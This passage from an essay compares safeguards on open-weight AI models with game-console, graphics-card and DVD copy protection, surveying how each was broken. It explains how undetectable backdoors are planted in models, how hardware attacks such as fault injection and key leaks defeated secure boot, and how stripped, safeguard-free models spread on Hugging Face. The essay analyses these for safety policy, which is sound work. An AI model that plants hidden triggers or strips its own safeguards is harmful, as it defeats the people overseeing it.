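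Such a model would still be less secure than one on the developer's server. Buterin points out that an obfuscated program can't prevent people from copying it, so it can't reliably keep a running record. If it were designed to shut down after ten suspicious questions, the holder could go back to a fresh copy after the ninth. The answers themselves also leak information. Cheng and colleagues show that an attacker can train an accurate substitute from about

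(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers, up to a constant factor, where d measures the complexity of the class of models, ε is the error the attacker will accept and δ is the chance of failure. This is a more serious problem for an owner who sells access than for one trying to prevent harm, because a substitute trained only on harmless answers and refusals need not learn the dangerous material. Obfuscation would also take away much of what people want from open weights, including the freedom to study and adapt the model.

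### Behaviour that no test can find

One strong theoretical result supports the idea that things can be hidden in models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves loans, and the contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

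The paper's first method works for any model. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature concealed in the input, and the model gives the contractor's chosen answer when the signature is valid. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model will not find an input that sets off the backdoor. The guarantee doesn't apply to a tester who can look inside the model.

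The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the model's weights, but only for certain kinds of training. In learning over random features, the model starts with randomly chosen measurements of the input and learns how much weight to give each one. The contractor uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all of its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The guarantee doesn't extend to large language models, which learn differently, but it shows that a person can have all of a model's weights and still be unable to find something hidden in them.

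Whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends partly on how it was planted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labelling training examples to mark which inputs should set off the behaviour. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a random key that made it computationally hard to learn. The result doesn't apply to the methods of Goldwasser and colleagues, which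 don't rely on labels alone.

Developers usually train refusals with labelled examples too, and the trigger is a dangerous request, which anyone can write. An attacker can write as many as they like and see at once whether the model refuses. A safeguard therefore has no equivalent of the secret signing key that makes the loan backdoor so hard to find.

### Hidden and permanent

Even a perfectly hidden behaviour may be easy to remove. Suppose the loan contractor's signature is stored in the last few decimal places of the applicant's income and savings. If the bank rounds every figure to the nearest dollar before giving it to the model, it erases the signature and disables the backdoor, even if it never knew there was one. Kaneko also treats removing a behaviour as a separate problem from detecting it or reconstructing its trigger.

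Conversely, the buyer of an engineering program could know that a dongle did half of the program's calculation and still be unable to run the program without the dongle.

A developer of an open-weight model needs this second property but not secrecy. Roughly, whatever changes an attacker makes to the weights within a given budget of money, data and computing time, the model should either remain unable to help with the dangerous task or become too damaged to be useful. The 2001 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what people can learn from a program, not what they can turn it into. For the same reason, proving that nobody can find a behaviour doesn't prove that the behaviour will survive fine-tuning.

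## Locks built into hardware: game consoles, graphics cards and encrypted weights

The owner of an ordinary computer can read and edit any program on it, so they can always tamper with a lock made of software. With a games console, one company designs both the software and the machine, and it can build a processor that refuses to run anything the company hasn't approved. The buyer still owns the console, but it is much less certain that they control it.

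The earliest locks on consoles checked the cartridge or disc but not the program on it, so a console would run any program once the check had passed. *Breaking the console*, by the engineer Sergio Prado, describes two of these locks. Nintendo put a chip in its 1985 console and a matching one in every licensed cartridge. The two chips ran the same program, and if their outputs differed, the console restarted once a second. Owners defeated the lock by disconnecting the chip in the console. Sony's 1994 PlayStation checked for a signal on the disc that home CD writers couldn't reproduce, so people soldered in a "modchip", a small circuit that supplied the signal.

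### Secure boot

Later consoles check the program instead, using digital signatures. The maker keeps a private key secret and puts a matching public key in every console. The maker uses the private key to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. An owner who extracts the public key from the console can't use it to sign other programs.

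Secure boot applies this check to everything the console runs, from the moment it is switched on:

1. The processor starts with a small program fixed permanently in the chip, the boot ROM. This is the root of trust, the code that checks everything after it.
2. The boot ROM reads the next program, a bootloader, from a memory chip that the owner could rewrite. It verifies the signature and stops if the check fails.
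3. The bootloader verifies the operating system in the same way, often through several intermediate stages. Many consoles also start a hypervisor, a supervising program that keeps the operating system and the games apart.
4. The operating system verifies each game before running it.

Every link follows the same rule:

run stage i + 1 only if Verify(public key, stage i + 1, signature) = true.

Each check is still a yes-or-no branch, like the licence checks that people remove from ordinary software. But the owner can't edit the first branch, because it is part of the silicon, and editing a later one invalidates the signature that the previous stage checks. If the boot ROM is sound and no later stage has an exploitable mistake, only approved code will run.

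A flaw in the boot ROM is more serious for the manufacturer than one in a later stage, because it lasts as long as the console. In a forum thread started by crtasm, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, the commenter Mike Hearn explains that Microsoft can replace every stage after the boot ROM with an update, then refuse online service to consoles that haven't installed it.

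### From the first Xbox to the Switch

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, had a chain of this kind, but its first link depended on a secret stored in every console. A 512-byte program inside a support chip held a key and used it to decrypt the bootloader. The program then checked for a fixed number near the end of the result to confirm that decryption had worked. Anyone who knew the key and the number could write a bootloader that the console would run.

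*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) explains how Huang obtained the secret program and its key at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program had to travel from the support chip to the main processor to run, and the designers left it unencrypted on the way because they assumed the connection was too fast for anyone to record. A commercial analyser for the connection cost more than $25,000, but Huang built his own recorder in three weeks of spare time for about $50 a board. Microsoft had also left a decoy program in the console's memory, with the wrong key and a slightly different algorithm, which confused him for a while.

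Every Xbox contained the same key, so what Huang learned from one console applied to all of them. He advised designers to assume that users will learn any secret "you ship … in your hardware", perhaps quickly. He recommended signatures, which would have left no useful key in the console, but doubted that the code to check them would fit in 512 bytes. Others found ways in that didn't need the key. The console read some of its start-up commands from unprotected memory, and altering them could make it skip the decryption step. Prado adds that several games mishandled saved-game files. Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, so one faulty game was enough to take it over.

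Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, did use signatures, and Sony made a mistake in producing them. It used ECDSA, the scheme whose keys designers later tried to hide in the white-box contests. To sign a file, the maker converts it to a number e, chooses a new random number m and publishes two values:

R = the x-coordinate of mG

S = (e + kR) / m

Here k is the private key, G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and the division is done modulo a public number. Someone who sees one signature has an equation for S with two unknowns, m and k. If m is different each time, every further signature adds another unknown along with another equation. Sony used the same m every time. Two signatures therefore gave two equations with the same two unknowns, which anyone can solve:

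m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

In December 2010, bushing, marcan and colleagues presented this result for the hacking group fail0verflow in *Console Hacking 2010*. George Hotz, another hacker, then published the private key, which let people sign their own programs as if they were Sony. According to Prado, Sony couldn't easily revoke the key because the console's root of trust relied on it.

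Attackers had already broken other layers of the PlayStation 3's security. Its hypervisor did not check whether the operating system was running approved code, so people could play copied games by exploiting a flaw in the operating system alone. Sony fixed that flaw, but attackers found a way to reinstall the older, vulnerable software.

The PlayStation 3 lasted four years before it was broken, but bushing and colleagues argue that the count should start when Sony closed the system, which makes it 12 months. The console originally let owners install Linux, which was what many console hackers wanted. Sony dropped that feature from a new model and later removed it from existing consoles too.

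Microsoft's Xbox 360 of 2005 was stronger than either. It encrypted its memory, ran a hypervisor and had fuses inside the chip that blew permanently to record updates, so the console would refuse older software. Attackers first got their own code running after about 12 months, but they found few mistakes to exploit. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* reports only one known software bug in the hypervisor before its author found another, many years after the console's release. One attack worked by loading an old, flawed version of the system, and Microsoft blocked it with an update.

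In 2011, two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros published the Reset Glitch Hack for Microsoft's Xbox 360. They found that a precisely timed electrical pulse could make the processor skip the comparison that checks whether a bootloader is genuine. The attack needed only cheap equipment. The code for the comparison was correct, so Microsoft could stop the attack only by changing the hardware in later consoles.

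The Nintendo Switch was compromised through a more ordinary error. Its boot ROM had a USB recovery mode that could accept more data than fit in the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote other memory and let an attacker take over before the console had checked any signature. Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw compromised the root of trust in a family of Nvidia chips, whatever software ran on them. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, fail0verflow says it found the same flaw independently and was about to publish when somebody else did. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) dates the disclosure to April 2018, 13 months after the console went on sale. Nintendo could fix the boot ROM only in new consoles.

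| Console | Released | What failed | Time until the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | Secret key sent unencrypted between chips | 4 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Old software reloaded; later, an induced hardware fault | 12 months to the first break; about 6 years to the hardware fault |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Random number reused in signatures | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed the system |
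| Switch | 2017 | Memory error in the boot ROM | 13 months |

The times for the first three consoles come mainly from bushing and colleagues, who measured how long it took for anyone to run unapproved code, which isn't always when piracy became easy. In all four cases, attackers exploited the way the company had built the system around the encryption and signatures, and no one broke the underlying mathematics. A more careful company might therefore do better.

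### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, with these failures in mind. Tony Chen, an engineer on the project, gave the first public description of its design in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). He started from the assumption that the attacker owns the console and can attach anything to it.

According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's notes on Chen's talk, Chen's team trusted only the processor, because the features on the chip were too small for anyone to alter economically. The team assumed that an attacker could read or replace the contents of the hard drive, the discs and even the working memory, and could tamper with every pin on the processor. It did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor company's laboratory. It aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about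 $600.

Several features followed from these assumptions:

- The console encrypts its memory, so a recording of the kind Huang made would contain only scrambled data.
- Each boot stage can reach only the keys it needs, and those keys become unavailable before the next stage begins. Someone who takes over the operating system can't go back for the key that decrypts the bootloader.
- Fuses record updates, so an owner can't reinstall an older version with a known flaw.
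- Each game runs in its own compartment, apart from the system that manages the console, as Branscombe (2020) explains in *Azure’s Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One*.
- The keys change between versions. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version of the software doesn't let anyone decrypt the next.

Nearly all of the system was therefore replaceable. Xbox One Research's *Bootloaders* lists three boot stages on the console's security processor alone, and only the first is fixed at the factory. Because Microsoft could not change that stage later, it had to be as close to perfect as possible. It contained about 19 kilobytes of program code, small enough for people to review line by line. It checked two signatures instead of one and confined parts of the boot process to restricted areas of memory. Microsoft disabled the connections that engineers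 normally use to watch a chip start up. It also added pauses of random length to make it harder for an attacker to time an electrical pulse, and it added checks to confirm that no step had been skipped.

Branscombe reported that the console could detect tampering with its voltage and blow fuses that permanently disabled it. Dave Weston, then Microsoft's director of operating system security, called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced".

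In 2019 Chen said that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both gone nearly six years without a crack that allowed piracy or cheating, longer than any console before them. He overstated Sony's record, since Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* says people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016. In 2024 a public exploit took over the part of the Xbox One's system that runs apps. One of the people who worked on it wrote in crtasm's thread that they didn't regard it as a proper hack, because it never reached the layer that controls the whole console. Other researchers nevertheless obtained decrypted games, so some of the copy protection had failed before anyone controlled the whole console.

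### Gaasedelen's break

In March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a complete break of the Xbox One at the RE//verse conference, more than twelve years after the console went on sale. Microsoft had stopped making it in 2020.

Someone had already read the boot ROM's code off the chip with an electron microscope, the kind of method Huang had rejected in 2002 as too slow and expensive. But Hearn wrote that having the code barely helped, because nobody could find a bug in it. Gaasedelen instead made the processor malfunction by briefly disturbing its power supply, which can cause it to skip or garble an instruction.

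His attack, called Bliss, needs two such faults in one start-up. The first stops the chip from turning on its memory protection. The second occurs while the boot ROM is copying in the next stage, and diverts the processor to the attacker's code. The console hasn't verified that stage yet, so the attacker controls which code it accepts as genuine from then on. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* reports that the attack gives control of every layer, including the hypervisor, and access to the keys that decrypt games and firmware.

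Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of each fault landing at about 1%. If the two are independent, the chance that both land in the same start-up is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Those odds would be excellent for a lock that an attacker could try only once. A failed attempt on a console costs nothing but a restart, however, and a small circuit can do the restarting. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

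1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts and 95% after about 30,000. If each attempt took ten seconds, that would be 19 hours and three and a half days. These figures apply only once the attacker has the right timing. Finding it took millions of runs, along with custom equipment for inferring what the chip was doing from its power use and other faint signals.

Microsoft can't patch the flaw because it is in the chip. But Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) notes that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X. It also requires opening the console, soldering on a microcontroller and removing components. Hearn pointed out that even a perfectly disguised console would be identifiable online as a 2013 model, so Microsoft could treat that model with more suspicion.

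The Xbox One's protection succeeded commercially, since it outlasted the console. Weak demand for a way around it may be part of the reason, because from 2016 owners could run their own apps through an official developer mode. Still, the Xbox One is good evidence that people can own a device without soon gaining control of it. Microsoft designed the processor, could replace almost all of the software and ran an online service that customers wanted to keep using. A developer who publishes weights that run on any computer has none of these advantages.

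### Nvidia's limit on mining

Consoles try to keep out unapproved programs. Nvidia tried something closer to an AI safeguard, a lock that let any buyer use the product but restricted one use. People were buying its graphics cards in bulk to mine cryptocurrency on Ethereum, which then paid computers for performing repetitive calculations, and too few cards were left for people who wanted to play games. Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale in February 2021, to recognise Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed, while running games normally. The company said the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that operates the card) authenticated one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

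Within three weeks, in March 2021, Nvidia itself released a test driver containing code meant for internal development, which switched the limit off on some systems. It withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. Nvidia then sold revised cards with a new version of the limiter that the old driver couldn't disable.

Miners next tried to get around the detection. By August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70% of full speed on the revised cards. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered essentially all of the speed. In September 2022 Ethereum changed to a system that doesn't use mining, and in October users found that a new Nvidia driver no longer applied the limit.

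Nvidia's limiter reduced the cards' value to miners for most of the time when it mattered. Even though it was partly in hardware, it was weaker than a console's lock because it had to infer a program's purpose from its behaviour, and miners could change the behaviour while keeping the result. A console checks whether a program has a valid signature, which has a definite answer. A model that refuses dangerous requests has to make the same kind of inference as the limiter, about what a user wants.

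### Running encrypted weights in a protected chip

Some researchers propose running AI models on hardware like the Xbox One's. The developer would distribute the weights in encrypted form, and only a protected part of a chip, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment, could decrypt and run them. According to Branscombe, Microsoft reused engineering from the Xbox One for its "confidential computing" service, which lets customers process sensitive data on Microsoft's computers while keeping it hidden from the people who run them.

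Cheng and colleagues include such a design among several ways to achieve what they call OML, for models that are open-access, monetizable and loyal to their owner's rules. It works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the model, together with the program that checks permissions, so that only a genuine enclave can decrypt them.
2. The enclave proves to the owner which program it is running. This proof is called attestation, and it relies on a signing key inside the chip.
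3. For each question x, the user sends the owner h(x), a scrambled stand-in that identifies the question without revealing it. The owner returns a permission token.
4. The enclave checks that the token matches the question. If it does, the enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts them again before finishing. Otherwise it returns noise or a refusal.

This fixes the weakness of the simple software wrapper, whose check a holder could find and delete. Here the holder can delete anything outside the enclave and still have only encrypted weights. They can't fine-tune the model either, so they can't train away its refusals. A filter on prompts and answers would also become useful again if it ran inside the enclave, because the holder couldn't leave it out. Unlike an obfuscated program, a chip can keep a permanent record, as the Xbox One does when it uses fuses to track its updates.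 A model could therefore shut down after repeated suspicious questions, and the user couldn't reset it by starting from a fresh copy.

The tokens provide limited safety because an owner who sees only h(x) can restrict who asks questions and how many, but can't see what the questions are about. Screening questions by content requires either the user to give up privacy or software in the enclave to screen them. An enclave also doesn't stop a user from getting a dangerous answer from the model with an ordinary prompt.

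Cheng and colleagues expect the enclave to slow a model only moderately. They say the method suits models with a small critical part but not those with billions of weights, because no commercial graphics chip offered an enclave. Their point about graphics chips is out of date, since Nvidia now sells data-centre chips with a confidential computing mode, beginning with the H100.

They compare the enclave with three other designs. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the holder could run the model on encrypted weights and only the owner could decrypt the answer. This needs no trusted chip, but it multiplies the computing time by between 1,000 and 100,000. An answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. A hybrid design would put only a small, essential part of the model in an enclave and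 obfuscate the rest. Its security would depend on how hard it is for the holder to rebuild the part in the enclave, and the same was true of dongles.

The version they actually built, OML 1.0, gives up on prevention. It trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, which act as fingerprints. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services, and if a model gives the secret answer without a matching report, its host loses the deposit. If a host hides a fraction α of its queries, the chance that it escapes n independent tests is

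(1 − α)ⁿ.

A host that hides a tenth of its traffic would therefore have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection in 44 tests. Cheng and colleagues embedded around 1,000 fingerprints in a model with about seven billion weights, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned such models on ordinary data, at least half of the fingerprints survived. Fingerprinting could work well for collecting fees from businesses, but it can't catch someone who runs the model privately, and it acts only after the model has answered.

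### Physical attacks on protected chips

Encrypted weights are only as safe as the enclave that decrypts them, and most enclaves were designed for cloud data centres, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the hardware. These enclaves protect a customer from the provider's software and from other customers. They were not designed to resist someone with physical access to the chip, which anyone running a downloaded model at home has.

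In the autumn of 2025, a team led by the Belgian university KU Leuven showed that a device costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could defeat the protections of both Intel and AMD enclaves. The same autumn, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 against newer servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. The processors in these servers encrypt their memory, but they always encrypt the same value at the same location in the same way. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers could work out secrets, including keys used for attestation.

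Losing an attestation key is especially serious for a scheme that distributes encrypted weights. With the key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine enclave, and the model's owner will then send that computer whatever it needs to decrypt the model. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics chips. Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves were not meant to resist physical attacks.

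These attacks target the connection between chips, as Huang's did in 2002, and cost about the same. Chip makers could make that connection harder to exploit by encrypting memory differently each time, with some loss of speed. Gaasedelen's 2026 attack is harder to prevent through chip design because it disturbs the processor itself. Chip makers can still make such faults harder to exploit. One participant in crtasm's thread says that parts of Nintendo's Switch 2 run two processor cores in step and compare them, so that a fault affecting only one core is detected.

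An AI developer could commission a chip built to the Xbox One's standard, but it would have to withstand much better-funded attacks. Microsoft wanted modifying a console to cost more than about $600, and anyone using Bliss has to modify each console separately. An attacker could justify spending far more than that on a single chip to get a leading model's weights. Extracting them once would give the attacker a permanently decrypted copy that could run on any suitable computer, without an enclave.

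### What happens to openness

Even if the chip were unbreakable, the developer would be giving away less than with ordinary open weights. Cheng and colleagues call their models open-access because anyone may download them and run them locally. This benefits a hospital or a bank, which can keep patient records or transactions on its own premises instead of sending them to the developer's servers. But as with obfuscation, people would lose the freedom to study and adapt the model. They also couldn't compress it for a smaller computer or run it on a chip the developer hadn't approved. If every question needs a token, the model also stops working when the owner stops issuing tokens.

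Releasing encrypted weights could be a step toward openness for a company that would otherwise keep its model on its own servers. If a company that now publishes its weights began encrypting them, its model would lose most of its openness.

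## How one break reaches everyone: DVD keys and shared cracks

How far a single break spreads depends on what the attacker can share. The attack that defeated DVD copy protection in 1999 was a small program that people who knew nothing about encryption could download and run on the films they owned. The 2026 attack on the Xbox One, by contrast, requires soldering inside each console.

### The secret in every DVD player

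Electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996. *Copyright and DRM* recounts that Hollywood refused to release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the companies added the hastily designed content scrambling system (CSS) at the last minute. Arguments over CSS delayed the launch. Its designers used 40-bit keys, which allow only about a trillion possibilities, because US export rules restricted strong encryption.

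A disc had to play on machines from many manufacturers, and a machine had to play films that came out years after its sale. CSS managed this with layers of keys. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, explains that every player held a small set of player keys. Each disc had its own disc key and carried 409 encrypted copies of it, each locked with a different player key. The player opened a copy that matched one of its keys and worked down from there:

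player key → disc key → title key → film

All players of the same model held the same keys. Anyone who extracted one working player key could therefore unlock the whole catalogue.

The DVD industry required companies that wrote player software to obfuscate it. But in the autumn of 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online worked out the algorithm and the keys from a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that saved an unprotected copy of a film. Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. Anderson thinks a break was inevitable because Linux users otherwise had to switch to Windows.

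Once the algorithm was public, other people found that CSS was far weaker than a cipher with 40-bit keys should be. In *More on CSS*, an email to a cryptography mailing list, Stevenson (1999) describes recovering a key in about 2¹⁶ steps if a few bytes of the cipher's output were known, which made the effective strength about 16 bits. He then published a way to extract player keys from a few discs, and a "deluge" of player keys followed. Another of his attacks needed no player key and found a disc's key in under 18 seconds on an ordinary PC. He concluded that CSS would have failed even if the keys in the hardware had stayed secret.

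The film studios sued, and in January 2000 a US judge ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off its website. The magazine complied but linked to other sites that offered the program, nearly 500 of them by July. According to Anderson, people saw the injunctions as censorship and put the code on T-shirts and into songs, which spread it further. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but a court acquitted him. The studios couldn't easily replace CSS either, because millions of households already owned players built for it.

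DVDs made a great deal of money anyway, and by 2008 they were earning Disney most of its income. The size of the files slowed sharing at first. Anderson observed in 2001 that sending a 4-gigabyte film to a friend took hours even on broadband.

### Blu-ray and HDCP

AACS, the copy protection system on Blu-ray and HD DVD, gave each player its own set of keys so that the licensing body could cancel some players' keys without disabling the other players. In December 2006 a programmer released a tool that decrypted a film if the user supplied that film's key, and people began extracting and sharing keys one film at a time. In February 2007 someone found a single key that opened every disc released until then. The licensing body demanded that websites remove the key, but users reposted it widely, as they had with DeCSS.

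AACS also allowed players to derive different keys from the same disc, so that a leaked key would help identify the player it came from. But studios didn't have to use this feature, and writers at Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog from Princeton University, had not yet seen a disc that used it.

HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Every device's keys come from one master key, a table of 40 by 40 numbers. Researchers warned in 2001 that someone who collected the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the table. In September 2010 someone posted the table anonymously, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. People could then generate valid keys for new devices, so cancelling the keys of particular devices now did little to stop them.

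### The darknet argument

In November 2002 four Microsoft engineers presented a general argument that DRM for popular works would fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from disks passed between friends to file-sharing networks. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They make three assumptions:

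1. Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three hold, a protection has to be perfect, because one unprotected copy can supply everyone. The computer scientist Edward Felten calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" in CITP's *DarkNet* (2002), a post from the same Princeton blog. Biddle and colleagues expected lawsuits to limit file sharing for a while but not to stop it.

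Ordinary people don't have to break DRM themselves, because they can search for a copy that somebody more skilled has already unlocked. The writer Cory Doctorow made this point in his 2004 *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, in response to the argument that DRM only has to stop ordinary people.

The paper concludes that how well DRM works depends partly on how easily people can share files. Large-scale sharing requires a way to get files out, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search. Lawyers had closed early music sites by going after the central servers that stored the files, and Napster by going after its central index. Biddle and colleagues thought that even easily broken DRM would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups of friends, and that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could get any file instantly.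 Real networks are somewhere in between, so the speed and convenience of sharing can matter more than the strength of the DRM.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" warned that stronger DRM could reduce sales, because a protected song is less useful than the same song from a file-sharing network. It argued that a seller competing with free copies should offer convenience and low prices.

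Much of this came true. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2007) cited the first reported break of AACS as evidence that the three assumptions still held. Ten years after the paper, Timothy B. Lee judged its predictions impressively accurate in *How four Microsoft engineers proved copy protection would fail* (Ars Technica, 2012). Apple dropped DRM from the songs in its iTunes store in 2009, and music and film then moved to subscription streaming. Netflix still uses DRM in web browsers, but people share copies of its programmes anyway. Most subscribers keep paying because a subscription is easier than looking for copies.

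Leaks were as hard to prevent as Biddle and colleagues expected, but they did not ruin the industry. A cheap and convenient official AI model may keep most people from bothering with an altered one, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the answers it refuses to give.

### Many attackers

The assumption that some copy will escape depends on the number of people trying as well as on their skill. If n people attack a protection independently, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

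1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the formula for repeated attempts on an Xbox One, with people in place of restarts. Suppose each attacker has one chance in a thousand. With 5,000 attackers, the chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

To get that figure below 1%, the designer would have to reduce each person's chance to about one in 500,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent. People use similar tools and try similar ideas, so they tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a protection has a flaw of the kind these attackers could find. If it does, each of them has a 1-in-200 chance of finding it, and if it doesn't, nobody can succeed. Each attacker's overall chance is the same as before:

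0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001.

But the chance that anybody succeeds is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 20%,

and doubling the number of attackers would hardly change it. The Xbox One's boot ROM, which held until Gaasedelen attacked its power supply instead of its code, may have been a case of this kind. A new kind of attack can therefore be worth more than thousands of extra people trying the old ones.

Attackers also build on one another's partial results, which makes success more likely. Stevenson could study the CSS cipher because somebody had already posted it, and others used his results to find player keys.

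The calculation is hardly needed for today's open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few minutes of training can undo current safeguards, so p is close to 1 for anyone with modest skills. The number of attackers would matter for a future safeguard that stopped nearly everyone.

### How much one break opens

Biddle and colleagues call a DRM system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from one player also works on others, and strong if the attacker has to start again with each player. CSS is their model example of a weak system. Even with a strong system, an attacker who breaks one player can share every film that player can open.

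| What people broke or leaked | What it opened |
|---|---|
| CSS, 1999 | Practically every DVD film |
| One film's AACS key, from late 2006 | That film |
| The shared AACS key, 2007 | Every disc released until then |
| HDCP master key, 2010 | Every device using the first version of HDCP |
| Xbox One boot ROM, 2026 | Each 2013-model console that someone modifies |

Open-weight models have no common secret like a CSS player key. Removing the refusals from one model doesn't change another's weights, so each new model has to be broken separately, as each film did before February 2007. But once one person has broken a particular model, nobody else needs to repeat the work.

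Removing the safeguards from each new model can also become routine. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks models altered in this way. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after software automated the job. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days. The need to repeat the work for each model currently gives developers very little protection, but it could give them more if a new kind of safeguard made the automated methods fail.

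### Altered models in public repositories

10a Labs found 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each altered model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site at the end of February 2026, so altered models and their copies made up about 0.4% of the total. That share is small, but a person looking for an altered model needs only one.

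Repackaging usually means compressing a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, which removes part of the obstacle Tse and colleagues pointed to. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs collected have between three and eight billion weights. At four bits per weight, eight billion weights take 4 gigabytes, about as much as a film on DVD. A model with a trillion weights would still take 500 gigabytes at that compression, and few people own a machine that could run it. The easiest models to share are therefore much less capable than the best ones.

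These counts are rough. 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, which can miss models whose descriptions don't mention the change. It sorted the results with a language model and did not measure how often that model was wrong. It also counted repositories, so the same weights may be counted more than once. Removal also does not always work completely. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

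In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models and training data each model came from and identified a larger number, 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Of these, 25 had more than a million downloads each. The total includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which was downloaded more than 19 million times. The download figures therefore show demand for unrestricted models in general, much of which may be harmless. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the models had spread to five other platforms.

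Deleting a model from one account does not remove other people's copies. But sharing is still fairly centralised, with three accounts producing 52% of the repackaged copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, and 10a Labs reports that downstream copies survive but doesn't say how many. Hugging Face acts only when users report a model, according to Lin and colleagues. By the darknet paper's reasoning, a site like this is as exposed to legal pressure as the early music servers were. If it stopped hosting altered models, they would move to less convenient channels, which would deter casual users more than determined ones.

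Convenience already seems to affect how widely people use these models. 10a Labs found that the number of new programs built on them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The growth began while existing altered models were becoming easier to install, months before automation increased the supply. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious.

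Models are also easier to substitute for one another than films are. A cracked copy of one film is no use to someone who wants to see another, but a person seeking help with a weapon can use any model that is capable enough. Suppose ten developers each publish such a model, and each safeguard has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An altered model also keeps working after its developer releases a better-protected successor, so the successor's safeguards can protect only the abilities that the older model lacked.

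Sharing altered models becomes more important as safeguards improve. As long as removing the safeguards takes minutes, downloading an altered model saves only those minutes. If removal took rare expertise and a million dollars' worth of computing, one person who did it and published the result would spare everyone else the work and expense. However, few people or organisations could do it, and those that could might prefer to keep the altered model to themselves.

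## Replacing broken protection after release: pay television and console updates

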